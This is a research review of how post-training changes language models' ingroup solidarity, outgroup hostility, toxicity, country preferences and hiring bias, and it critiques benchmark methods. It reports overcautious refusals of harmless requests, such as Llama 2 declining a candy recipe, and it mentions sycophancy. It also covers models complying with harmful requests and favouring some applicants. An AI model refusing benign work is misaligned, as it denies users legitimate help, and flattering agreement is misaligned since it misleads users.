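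Dolly's results suggest that the changes in solidarity and hostility need different explanations. Databricks tuned Dolly only on example answers, and on the bare prompt it behaved much like its base model. Switching to the longer prompt lowered its solidarity from around 2 to around 1, so preference tuning isn't needed to explain a similar drop in Llama 2's chat models. The switch affected Dolly's hostility much less. It stayed between 1.43 and 1.96, whereas the Llama 2 chat models were below 1 on the same prompt. It is reasonable to credit tuning with some of that difference, though the comparison is loose because Dolly and Llama 2 are different models.

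Neither Dolly nor Gemma-IT is a base model, so giving base models the longer prompt would settle the matter. Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They showed base models a snippet of dialogue between a person and an assistant, taken from a dataset of rated conversations, in which another person then joined and asked for help completing "They are" or "We are". Some models showed less solidarity than on the bare prompt, but all of them showed significant hostility, well above their solidarity.

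A base model's hostility persists in a conversational setting, which is some evidence that tuning has a real effect. But the researchers found negative attitudes toward outgroups in the dialogues and suspected that these had raised the scores. The check therefore doesn't show how a base model would have scored with a random web sentence, which is a much milder context.

One of the pairs was also mismatched. The researchers compared Mixtral 8x7B, a large model from Mistral, with OpenChat 3.5, which has only 7 billion parameters and is built on the smaller Mistral-7B. This probably matters less than the prompts. OpenChat's ratios of 0.97 and 0.68 are far below those of either base model, and Mixtral's own tuned version had ratios of 1.14 and 0.99.

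### Separating the two stages of tuning

The same tables include a cleaner comparison between Tulu 2 and Tulu 2 DPO, which both received the longer prompt. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 2 by instruction-tuning Llama 2, and Tulu 2 DPO is the same model after preference tuning.

| Model size | Solidarity: instruction-tuned → after DPO | Hostility: instruction-tuned → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
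| 7B | 1.27 → 1.39 | 0.99 → 1.53 |
| 13B | 1.63 → 1.04 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
| 70B | 1.39 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.79 |

DPO reduced solidarity to about 1 in the two larger models, and the confidence intervals before and after tuning do not overlap. In the 7-billion-parameter model, solidarity stayed about the same and hostility rose, but the intervals for hostility overlap, so the increase could be due to chance.

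The hostility ratio was already close to 1 at every size before DPO began, so preference tuning had no measurable hostility left to reduce on this prompt. OLMo-7B, another open model from the same institute, also had a hostility ratio close to 1 (0.97) after instruction tuning alone. But its solidarity was 1.72 at that stage and 1.77 after preference tuning, almost the same as the base model's 1.74 on the bare prompt. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always have the effect that DPO had on the larger Tulu models.

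On the longer prompt, 13 of the 28 tuned models still had solidarity ratios clearly above 1, with p-values under 0.001. Only two, both versions of Dolly, had hostility ratios as clearly above 1. The researchers suggest that the persistent solidarity may be related to sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to flatter and agree with users, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that "we" in a tuned model's answer often means a business or a helpful team, and people usually describe those in flattering terms.

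### Sentences that never reached the count

Before measuring anything, Hu and colleagues discarded generally between 40% and 70% of the sentences the models wrote, mainly to remove repetition. In every model for which they report the rates, the filter removed a larger share of "we" sentences than of "they" sentences. It kept 29% of the "we" sentences and 58% of the "they" sentences from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and 8% and 41% from Jurassic-2 on the bare prompt.

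Filtering out repetitive sentences matters most for chat models, because those sentences are often their most typical ones. If a model's usual answer is a variant of being ready for a challenge, the filter keeps a few examples and discards the rest. The final score then describes the model's more unusual sentences about "we". It may understate the solidarity users would see, though removing cheerful stock phrases about "they" could have the opposite effect. The retention rates don't show which sentences were removed.

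The filter is less of a concern for the instruction-tuned pairs on the bare prompt. It kept similar shares of sentences from BLOOM-3B (34% and 45%) and BLOOMZ-3B (37% and 48%).

Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of hostility. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier marked a BLOOM sentence that apologizes for an inconvenience as negative, so the test counts it as a negative remark about "we". Similarly, a sympathetic sentence such as "They are still grieving for their son" would probably count toward outgroup hostility.

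Differences in topic seem to be a smaller problem. The researchers sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and found that "we" and "they" sentences differed in topic. After they added topic to the regression, 44 of the models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility, and the average ratios remained around 2 and 2.3.

### The same test in Chinese

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for ten Chinese models, five base and five tuned. They used eight sentence openings, such as "We usually" and "They believe", and classified the tone of each sentence by the majority vote of three classifiers. On a sample of 200 sentences, the majority vote agreed with human readers 83.5% of the time.

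They also scored every sentence for toxicity, because a negative tone is different from hostility. Criticism of a policy is negative but harmless, for example, and a patronizing compliment about women may do harm despite its positive tone. The scores came from Perspective, an automated tool for rating online comments, which defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

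Most of the models favored "we" in tone, but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, a small effect compared with the English results. The base models showed considerably more hostility than solidarity. Most of the tuned models had smaller and more even gaps, but Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was an exception.

Toxicity followed a different pattern. Nearly all the models, including tuned ones, wrote sentences about "they" that were more toxic than those about "we", typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are small, and an average can't show whether many sentences were slightly ruder or a few were vicious. Still, they suggest that tuning can even out the general tone without removing the difference in toxicity. This would fit the idea that raters reward a pleasant tone overall.

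Written Chinese has a default word for "they" when it refers to people and another for groups of women, both pronounced the same way. Several models, especially base models, produced more toxic sentences for the feminine form than for the default one. The tuned models' sentences were about equal in tone for the two forms.

However, the study is weaker evidence about post-training than its design suggests. Four of the five tuned models were commercial systems such as DeepSeek-V3 and Baidu's ERNIE, and the researchers did not test their base versions. The base models in the study were mostly small ones from other families, so something other than tuning may explain the contrast. When tuned models refused the short openings, the researchers also added a neutral sentence before the request, which brings back the problem with the prompts.

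Qwen3-8B and its base version are the only matched pair, so only their comparison could have isolated the effect of tuning. But the filter kept between 15% and 23% of the tuned model's sentences, depending on the pronoun, and between 60% and 68% of the base model's. The comparison is therefore between a small, unusual subset of the tuned model's sentences and a fairly ordinary sample of the base model's.

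Liu and colleagues also had the Qwen base model complete sentences about 240 social groups, with openings like "As Japanese people, they are". The gaps were largest for gender, race and nationality, where the odds ratios typically exceeded 1.4. For ethnic groups within China and for levels of education, they were near 1 or reversed. The researchers suggest that safety training might have softened the output for some sensitive categories, but this is implausible for a base model, which hasn't had safety training. Developers may have filtered the pretraining text, or Chinese websites may discuss these groups differently.

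### Newer models

Prama and colleagues repeated the "We are" and "They are" test on five models from 2024 and 2025 but did not test their base versions. They used GPT-4.1 instead of a sentiment classifier to rate each sentence from 0 to 100 for favoritism or hostility. Its ratings differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average.

| Model | Ingroup solidarity score | Outgroup hostility score |
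|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

The researchers conclude that all five models show solidarity and that all but DeepSeek show hostility. It is unclear how they drew that line, since DeepSeek's hostility score is higher than GPT-4.1's and practically equal to Grok's. The scale also has no point that marks an unbiased model, as an odds ratio of 1 would. GPT-4.1 was also rating its own sentences. The high solidarity scores make it unlikely that newer models have stopped praising "we", but they don't show much about what tuning contributed.

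The same researchers tested OLMoE, a small open model that scored only 20 for solidarity and 13 for hostility. They attribute the low scores to the lack of social media in its pretraining data, although that data did include a large general web collection. If pretraining data can change the scores that much, comparing unrelated base and tuned models is nearly useless for measuring the effect of tuning.

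The underlying gap also appears in models from 2024 or later. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reports it in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2 and Llama 3, both in next-token probabilities and in 30-token continuations.

### Real conversations

Because most users don't type prompts like those used in the laboratory, Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations for sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 different models. The researchers found 20,754 such sentences by models and 4,641 by users.

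The models' sentences had 80% higher odds of being positive when they started with "We are" rather than "They are", and 57% higher odds of being negative when they started with "They are" rather than "We are". For users' sentences, the figures were 86% and 158%. The models were thus about as favorable to "we" as the users they were talking to, and considerably less negative about "they".

Chat models showed larger gaps in WildChat conversations than in laboratory tests. With the longer prompt in the laboratory, GPT-4 had ratios of 1.04 and 1.00, which indicate practically no favoritism. In the WildChat conversations, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Hu and colleagues found ratios of 1.71 and 1.40. They suggest that users' own hostility may influence the replies, or that the effects of tuning weaken over a long exchange.

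There are also more ordinary explanations. Users ask chatbots to draft announcements, cover letters and stories, so the "we" in "We are delighted" may refer to the user's employer. "They" can also refer to things, so "They are prone to overheating" in a warning about certain batteries could count as a negative sentence about an outgroup.

Chinese conversations avoid the second difficulty because written Chinese has a separate pronoun for things. Liu and colleagues found 4,079 relevant sentences in the Chinese part of WildChat. The chatbots' sentences again showed both solidarity and hostility, and remarks about objects can't explain this result. The users' sentences showed neither to a significant degree, the reverse of the English result for hostility. But only 493 of the sentences came from users, and about 85% of the whole set came from conversations with GPT-3.5, so the contrast between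 users and chatbots may not be reliable.

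## Dehumanizing and hateful language before and after tuning

Developers usually measure how often a model writes something hateful by giving it prompts that mention particular groups or are likely to draw offensive text. A classifier, a smaller model that recognizes such text, scores each output from 0 to 1, and developers report the share of outputs that score above a threshold, often 0.5. The tone of a model's sentence completions is a poor guide to how often it writes something hateful.

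### Common test sets

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two of the best-known datasets. One is RealToxicityPrompts, which contains 99,442 sentence beginnings from web pages, most of them harmless. Researchers usually score a model's continuations with Perspective, the comment-rating tool used in the Chinese study. The dataset isn't organized by group, so a toxic continuation may just contain swearing.

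ToxiGen contains about 274,000 sentences that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and women. Some are neutral, and others are hateful but mostly avoid openly offensive words. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, each prompt lists ten toxic sentences about a group, and the test measures whether the model adds another.

A third set, BOLD, contains 23,679 short openings from Wikipedia articles, sorted by race, gender, religion, political ideology and profession. Researchers often compare the sentiment of the models' continuations instead of their toxicity.

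### Scores from developers' reports

Meta published ToxiGen scores for both stages in *Llama 2* (2023), along with scores for two pairs of models from other developers:

| Model | Toxic outputs, base | Toxic outputs, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| MPT 7B | 22.32% | 16.33% |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53% | 7.89% |

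Tuning lowered the rate to practically zero in Llama 2, but only by about a quarter in MPT and about half in Falcon. Meta tuned Llama 2 specifically for safety, which may explain the difference. Its annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a separate reward model scored how safe the answers were.

The base models' high rates depend heavily on the prompts. When a prompt consists of hateful sentences, a base model that adds another is predicting the text correctly. A similar classifier flagged only about 0.2% of the documents in a sample of Llama 2's pretraining data, so the base models would presumably write far less hateful text in response to ordinary prompts.

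Averages can also hide differences between groups. In MPT, tuning roughly halved the rate for Muslims (from 23.5% to 11.3%) and women (from 24.3% to 13.0%) but barely changed it for Latinos (from 28.4% to 25.3%) and Asians (from 15.4% to 15.9%).

On BOLD, Meta measured sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. Tuning made the text about most racial groups and both genders more positive and narrowed some of the gaps between groups. In the 70B model, the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.44 for male actors and from 0.44 to 0.49 for actresses. European Americans had the lowest score of four racial groups both before and after tuning. The scored text includes the Wikipedia openings used as prompts, which may account for some of the differences between groups. The changes come from the model, because the openings are the same before and after tuning.

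*OLMo* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on its first fully open model, gives separate results for instruction tuning and DPO. The ToxiGen rate was 81.4% in the base model, 14.4% after instruction tuning and 1.7% after DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, it was 7.0% after instruction tuning and 0.5% after DPO. OLMo's drop after instruction tuning is hard to interpret because the base model received the raw prompts instead of a request in a chat format, but this problem doesn't affect the drops after DPO.

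Even before DPO, neither model showed measurable hostility in Hu and colleagues' sentence completions, but both produced toxic text when given ToxiGen's hateful prompts. They produced much less of it after DPO.

By the time of Olmo 3, ToxiGen scores no longer differed between models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model had a perfect score after instruction tuning, after DPO and at the end of training, as did every model it was compared with. Ettinger and colleagues' safety tables don't include the base model.

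Latif, Dailey and colleagues filled that gap in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) with two broader sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated unsafe.

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
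| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

All of the improvement came from instruction tuning, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The requests also cover crime, weapons and other dangers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about hate.

Post-training can also make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. The Allen Institute produced some versions of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The version trained on general requests gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Perhaps the base model often failed to produce a usable answer, and the training mainly taught it to answer.

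### Tests by outside researchers

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four matched pairs of models on 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts. Its classifier defines toxicity as abusive speech that targets characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or gender, so swearing alone shouldn't count.

| Model | All prompts: base → tuned | Race | Gender | Religion |
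|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% → 6.3% | 11% → 12% | 7% → 15% | 16% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% → 4.1% | 9% → 3% | 9% → 4% | 4% → 9% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% → 1.1% | 5% → 1% | 4% → 1% | 5% → 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% → 0.6% | 12% → 1% | 9% → 0% | 11% → 1% |

The overall toxicity rate fell after tuning in every pair of models. Toxicity rose on gender in Llama 2 and on religion in Llama 3.1, but each topic had only 100 prompts, so both increases could be due to chance. The tuned Llama 2's 6.3% rate is more surprising, since Meta had found no toxic outputs from the same model on ToxiGen.

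Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, used Perspective to score outputs from toxic and harmless prompts separately. On harmless prompts, the toxicity rate fell from 20.3% in base Llama 3.1 8B to 2.6% after tuning, and from 21.7% to 4.7% in Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts, most outputs were still toxic after tuning, with the rate falling from 98.8% to 62.8% in Llama and from 99.5% to 79.3% in Mistral.

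These percentages are probably the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic output. The researchers describe them as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because the base models' average *maximum* score on the toxic prompts was only about 0.85.

Suppression would produce this pattern. But profanity and insults contributed more to the scores than attacks on people's identity did. A tuned model may continue vulgar text in a vulgar style without expressing hostility toward any group.

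### Different scores for the same model

Falcon-Instruct 7B wrote toxic text in 7.9% of cases in Meta's ToxiGen test and in 70.7% of cases in the Allen Institute's. The Allen Institute used only hateful prompts, while Meta's set included neutral ones. The difference in prompts could explain the whole gap only if nearly 90% of Meta's prompts were neutral and the model never responded to those with toxic text.

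Results for newer models conflict in similar ways. Ettinger and colleagues report no toxic outputs from Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that 37.1% of outputs from the model's instruction-tuned version were toxic on prompts from the same dataset. One plausible reason is that models can easily detect an instruction to write hateful sentences, but may be less likely to refuse when given a text to continue. The choice of classifier could also matter.

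Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of the task directly. When five tuned models summarized ToxiGen's hateful sentences instead of responding to them, the classifier flagged more outputs from every model. For each model, at least five times as many sentences led to a flagged output only in the summarizing task as only in the responding task.

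It is unclear how much of this is hostility. An accurate summary of a hateful sentence has to convey its content, and a classifier may flag the summary even if the model attributes the view to someone else. Either way, a near-zero score on one task doesn't mean the model will score near zero on another.

### Refusals and unusable answers

In toxicity tests, a polite refusal normally counts as a non-toxic output. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 prompts and gives a toxic answer to one of the other two. Its toxicity rate is 1%, although half of its actual answers were toxic.

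Meta's experiments suggest that refusals could affect ToxiGen scores. As Meta increased the share of safety data in training, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests with alarming keywords rose from 15% to 27%. Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, treating it as an illegal drug. If a model similarly refused to continue neutral sentences about Muslims, its ToxiGen score would improve.

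Empty answers can have the same effect. Latif and colleagues counted missing or blocked answers as safe in their audit, and about a fifth of the prompts they sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got such an answer. Excluding those prompts raises the unsafe rate on AILuminate only from 2.5% to 3.0%, so the distortion is small here.

It can be much larger. When the same researchers made Olmo 3 choose its words very randomly, its output became incoherent, so the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell to zero on one measure.

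*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to pick out such unusable answers by checking whether each output followed the instructions, regardless of toxicity.

### What classifiers flag and miss

Some classifiers rate text as more toxic just because it mentions a minority. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that Perspective overestimates toxicity in language associated with marginalized groups and in nonstandard dialects. This can distort comparisons between base and tuned models. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences about minorities. A base model that writes only harmless sentences about them will score 10%, while a tuned model that avoids the subject will score zero. The drop would look like a reduction in hate even though the base model wrote nothing hateful.

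The same problem affects a finding by Zhang and colleagues. They noticed that the prompts that led to highly toxic outputs often contained words for minority groups, and they suggest that such words trigger toxic text. But they used Perspective to select those outputs, so Perspective's sensitivity to these words could have produced the pattern.

Classifiers also miss hateful text in unfamiliar vocabulary. Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts in the language of finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering while preserving their meaning. On the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective flagged fewer outputs in all four versions, though some of the rewritten prompts may have been milder.

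An improvement can look larger or smaller depending on the judge. With Claude Haiku as judge, the unsafe rate of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on SORRY-Bench fell tenfold between the base and final versions, from 39.0% to 3.9%. With the benchmark's own judge, which measures how often a model fulfills the request, it fell by slightly more than half, from 55.4% to 24.1%. Scores from different years are also harder to compare because Perspective can change between versions, as *TriEval* (2026) notes.

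A toxicity classifier is also the wrong tool for finding polite exclusion. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 7B Instruct had a perfect ToxiGen score both after instruction tuning and at the end of training, yet it still showed bias on BBQ, a set of questions that checks for stereotyped answers. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, where a score of 0 means no bias, it scored 9.1 at the first point and 8.6 at the second.

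### Dehumanization as a separate measure

Researchers have built tools to detect dehumanizing language in human-written text. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* relies mainly on vocabulary. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) contains 565,304 paragraphs from subtitles and web forums, and a classifier marked about 8% of them as dehumanizing. The classifier mainly detects negative animal metaphors, moral disgust and extremely negative judgments about ethnicity and sexuality. The forum posts come from Common Crawl, a web archive that also supplied most of Olmo 3's pretraining text, so base models have probably been trained on many sentences of this kind.

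Neither work scores the output of language models. Nor does any of the base-and-tuned comparisons above count comparisons to animals, vermin, disease or machines, or denials of feeling and agency. They offer only toxicity and sentiment scores, which overlap with dehumanization imperfectly, as some invented sentences illustrate:

| Sentence | Negative in tone | Insulting | Dehumanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
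| "They are having a hard winter." | Yes | No | No |
| "They are rude to everyone." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "They swarm in like ants." | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparison to animals |
| "They don't really feel grief." | Somewhat | Perhaps | Yes, by denial of feeling |
| "They are units we can swap out." | No | Not openly | Yes, by comparison to machines |

A toxicity classifier would probably catch the sentence about ants, so a large drop in toxicity likely means that crude animal comparisons also became rarer, at least on the test prompts. ToxiGen is better evidence for this than RealToxicityPrompts because its hateful sentences target groups and don't depend on swearing.

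The last two sentences could easily escape a classifier, so toxicity scores reveal little about whether tuning makes such statements rarer.

Running the 2024 classifier on the outputs of a few matched pairs would be a first test that takes little compute. Human readers would need to check its labels, because it was trained on subtitles and forum posts and might misclassify a chatbot's more formal prose.

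## Choices between countries and between job applicants

A model can avoid insults and still favor one group whenever it has to choose. Researchers have tested this by asking models which of two countries behaved better in a dispute and which of two applicants an employer should interview. In both kinds of test, tuned models often show stronger preferences than their base models, even though they usually produce less hostile language.

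### Disputes between two countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three pairs come from Western companies (Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

The researchers used 79 scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. Other scenarios involve espionage, trade pressure or border fighting. The researchers filled the blanks with all 28 pairs of eight countries, including China, France and the United States. The models received each scenario in English, French and Chinese and had to answer with the letter A or B.

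The design separates a preference for a country from other habits in three ways. Each type of scenario has one version in which the first-named country is the aggressor and another in which it is the defender. The countries also appear in both orders, because many models favor one answer letter. The researchers also asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favors China should pick China for "more" and the other country for "less", whereas a model that just picks the more familiar name would give the same answer both times.

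The main analysis used only the 31 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions pointed in opposite directions for at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Selecting scenarios by the models' own answers could exaggerate the preferences, but a looser threshold, which kept 75 scenarios, gave effects in the same direction.

The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to A and B as the next token. China's score is

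score = ½ · [ log(P(A)/P(B)) with China as A + log(P(B)/P(A)) with China as B ]

Suppose the first term is +2.5 and the second is −1.5. The model then has a 2-point preference for the letter A, which cancels out, and a 0.5-point preference for China. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

### Which models moved toward China

These are the scores for English prompts. The approximate figures follow from averages that the researchers report.

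| Model and developer's country | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 (United States) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (United States) | about −0.3 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

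All the families except Yi, six of the seven, moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. That direction is toward China for Chinese companies and away from China for Western ones, which is not the same as toward their own country.

After post-training, the Chinese models did not consistently favor China. Only Qwen clearly favored it, with odds of about 18 to 1. Baichuan's final score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other five tuned models scored below zero.

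Qwen's preference was broad, but it was strongest against Japan (+4.39), the United States (+4.34) and France (+4.24), and much weaker against Venezuela (+1.11) and Indonesia (+0.78). Among invented countries, Qwen most favored "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favored "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral most favored Bretherland. Memorized facts about real governments can't fully explain these choices.

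Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference, but 44% of the preference remained on the "more justified" question and 64% on the "less justified" one. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) similarly reports that simple instructions had limited effect on models' preferences for one country's account of historical events over another's.

The language of the prompt also mattered. The tuned Mistral model disfavored France in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45). Six of the seven tuned models scored above zero in Bladon and Bent's table of French-language results, with Gemma at +0.57, although Bladon and Bent describe Mistral's score as the only positive one for France among the tuned models. Mistral stands out for the size of the change between languages, but that size is uncertain because the model gave A and B a combined probability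 of only 9% in English.

### Weaknesses of the country test

The direction of the changes is weak evidence by itself. If each family had an even chance of moving either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032, but there are only seven families, and two of them are doubtful.

One doubtful family is GLM, whose base model disfavored China much more than the other six did. Its preferences between countries also weakened after post-training, while those of every other family strengthened. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published base model had already been trained on some instruction data. The other doubtful family is Mistral, whose base model gave A and B a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score reflects the ratio between two answers it would almost never give. Without these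 two families, four of five moved in the expected direction, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.375).

Answer formats can change the direction of a result. The tuned GLM model begins its answers with a line break, and Yi often begins with a bracket, so the researchers supplied these characters and then measured the probabilities of A and B. This correction changed Yi's measured shift from 0.25 toward China to 0.25 away from it.

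Prompt differences are less of a problem here than in the "We are" and "They are" tests. The tuned models received an extra sentence about valid perspectives on both sides, but when the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Mistral the same wording, the changes after tuning differed from those first measured by at most 0.31.

Qwen's large score also overstates what a user would see. When asked for a short explanation before the final answer, Qwen tended to choose option B whichever country it was, so its choices were split almost evenly between China and the opponent. The probabilities for the final answer still leaned toward China, but the score was only +0.84. GLM's score moved away from zero, from −0.10 to −2.47, which makes its apparent neutrality doubtful too.

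The biggest uncertainty, as usual with base models, is that a near-zero score may only mean the test failed to draw out a preference. Qwen's base model did answer with A or B nearly every time, but that doesn't show that the scenario influenced its choice. If it picked letters mostly by position, averaging over both orders would produce a score near zero whatever associations it had learned. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden preferences in the base models. A useful control would be a set of disputes in which one side is obviously in the wrong. If a base model couldn't identify the guilty side in those, its neutral scores elsewhere wouldn't be evidence that it lacked a preference.

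### Other evidence on national preferences

The models in that study were small, and the scenarios deliberately left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and similar disputes. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger, newer chat models on these subjects. Each question was asked in two opposite forms, so a model that agreed with everything would average zero. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), all five Chinese models leaned toward China, averaging −0.75. The five American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar.

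Every model, including the American ones, leaned further toward China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. A smaller test in Portuguese produced only about a seventh of that change, so switching away from English doesn't explain most of the shift. A more likely cause is the Chinese text the models were trained on. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present evidence from six studies for this kind of influence. They found that models are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and they argue that state-controlled media affect models through the training data.

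This conflicts more with the title of Bladon and Bent's paper than with their data. Post-training could determine how readily a model takes a side, while its training text in each language influences which side it takes. In Bladon and Bent's test, switching from English to Chinese moved all seven base models somewhat toward China, and the average shift was not significantly different in the tuned models. Post-training can't explain the base models' shifts unless their training data already included some instruction data.

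The developer's country also poorly predicts a model's general values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares the survey answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese changed this only slightly.

### Job applicants with stated identities

Hiring experiments can include the control that the country test lacks, a check on whether a base model responds to qualifications at all. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, generated applicants for 177 occupations from American labor statistics. They made eight copies of each résumé, which differed only in a block of text stating the applicant's gender (male or female) and race (Black or White), and whether they reported a disability.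 Each model then chose between two applicants with different qualifications 70,800 times.

The study covers 20 tuned models and nine base models, which form ten matched pairs because two tuned models share a base. (One pair is a loose match, since it compares Llama 3.3 with the base model of Llama 3.1.) The researchers fitted a regression of the form

log(P(choose i)/P(choose j)) = β · (difference in group) + δ · (difference in qualifications) + λ · (difference in position)

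with a separate β for gender, race and disability and a separate δ for each qualification. The table gives the estimates for the matched pairs.

| Difference between applicants | Base | Tuned | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black instead of White | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled instead of not disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 |
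| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades higher by one standard deviation | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 |

By these numbers, a base model choosing between two equally qualified applicants would pick a woman over a man 50.6% of the time, and a tuned model would do so 53.2% of the time. The rates for picking a Black applicant over a White one are 50.5% and 52.4%, and the rates for picking a disabled applicant over one without a disability are 49.1% and 47.8%.

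Post-training amplifies the role of identity in hiring, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but it amplifies the role of qualifications by a similar factor. The base models' choices were close to random, so training that only taught them to use the résumés would strengthen every measured preference without adding new ones.

One way to allow for this is to express each effect in years of education. In the base models, being a woman was worth about 1.2 years and being Black about 0.9. After tuning, these values were nearly the same, at 1.3 and 1.0, while the disability penalty fell from about 1.6 years to 0.9. The amplification still matters in practice, because an applicant with a disability has a lower chance against an equally qualified rival when a tuned model decides than when a base model does. But it is weak evidence that post-training created the preferences.

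For comparison, a large review of experiments with human employers found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than applicants without disabilities. Women received 4% more than men. Averaged over the 20 tuned models, the corresponding gaps were 9% in favor of Black applicants, 6% against disabled applicants and 13% in favor of women. However, the models read a block of demographic labels, whereas human employers usually infer race from a name.

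### Job applicants with names and graduation dates

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used more realistic signals in ten other matched pairs. Applicants' names indicated their race and gender, and their year of college graduation indicated their age. Each model made 121,600 choices between two applicants.

On average, post-training shifted the models' choices toward applicants with Black names by 1.5 percentage points and toward women by 1.1. But the racial shift came almost entirely from two of the ten models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions chose applicants with Black names about 7 points less often than those with White names, and their tuned versions showed almost no gap, so post-training reduced an existing penalty rather than creating favoritism.

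The results for age are less reassuring, because the penalty for applicants over 40 grew in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. In Granite it rose from zero to 10 points. Bone and colleagues also measured the penalty in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage of training. It was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after instruction tuning, 9.4 after preference tuning with DPO and 9.3 after reinforcement learning, so preference tuning can't have caused the increase in this model.

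Some base models' weak response to qualifications also complicates this finding. Granite's base model hardly reacted to how well an applicant's skills matched the job, so its neutrality on age may mean little. Four base models (Ernie, Falcon, GLM and Qwen) already reacted strongly to skills. The age penalty grew in two of these and shrank in two, but it grew in all six of the others, including Olmo, whose base model responded to skills moderately well. Part of the average increase may therefore come from tuned models responding more to the résumés.

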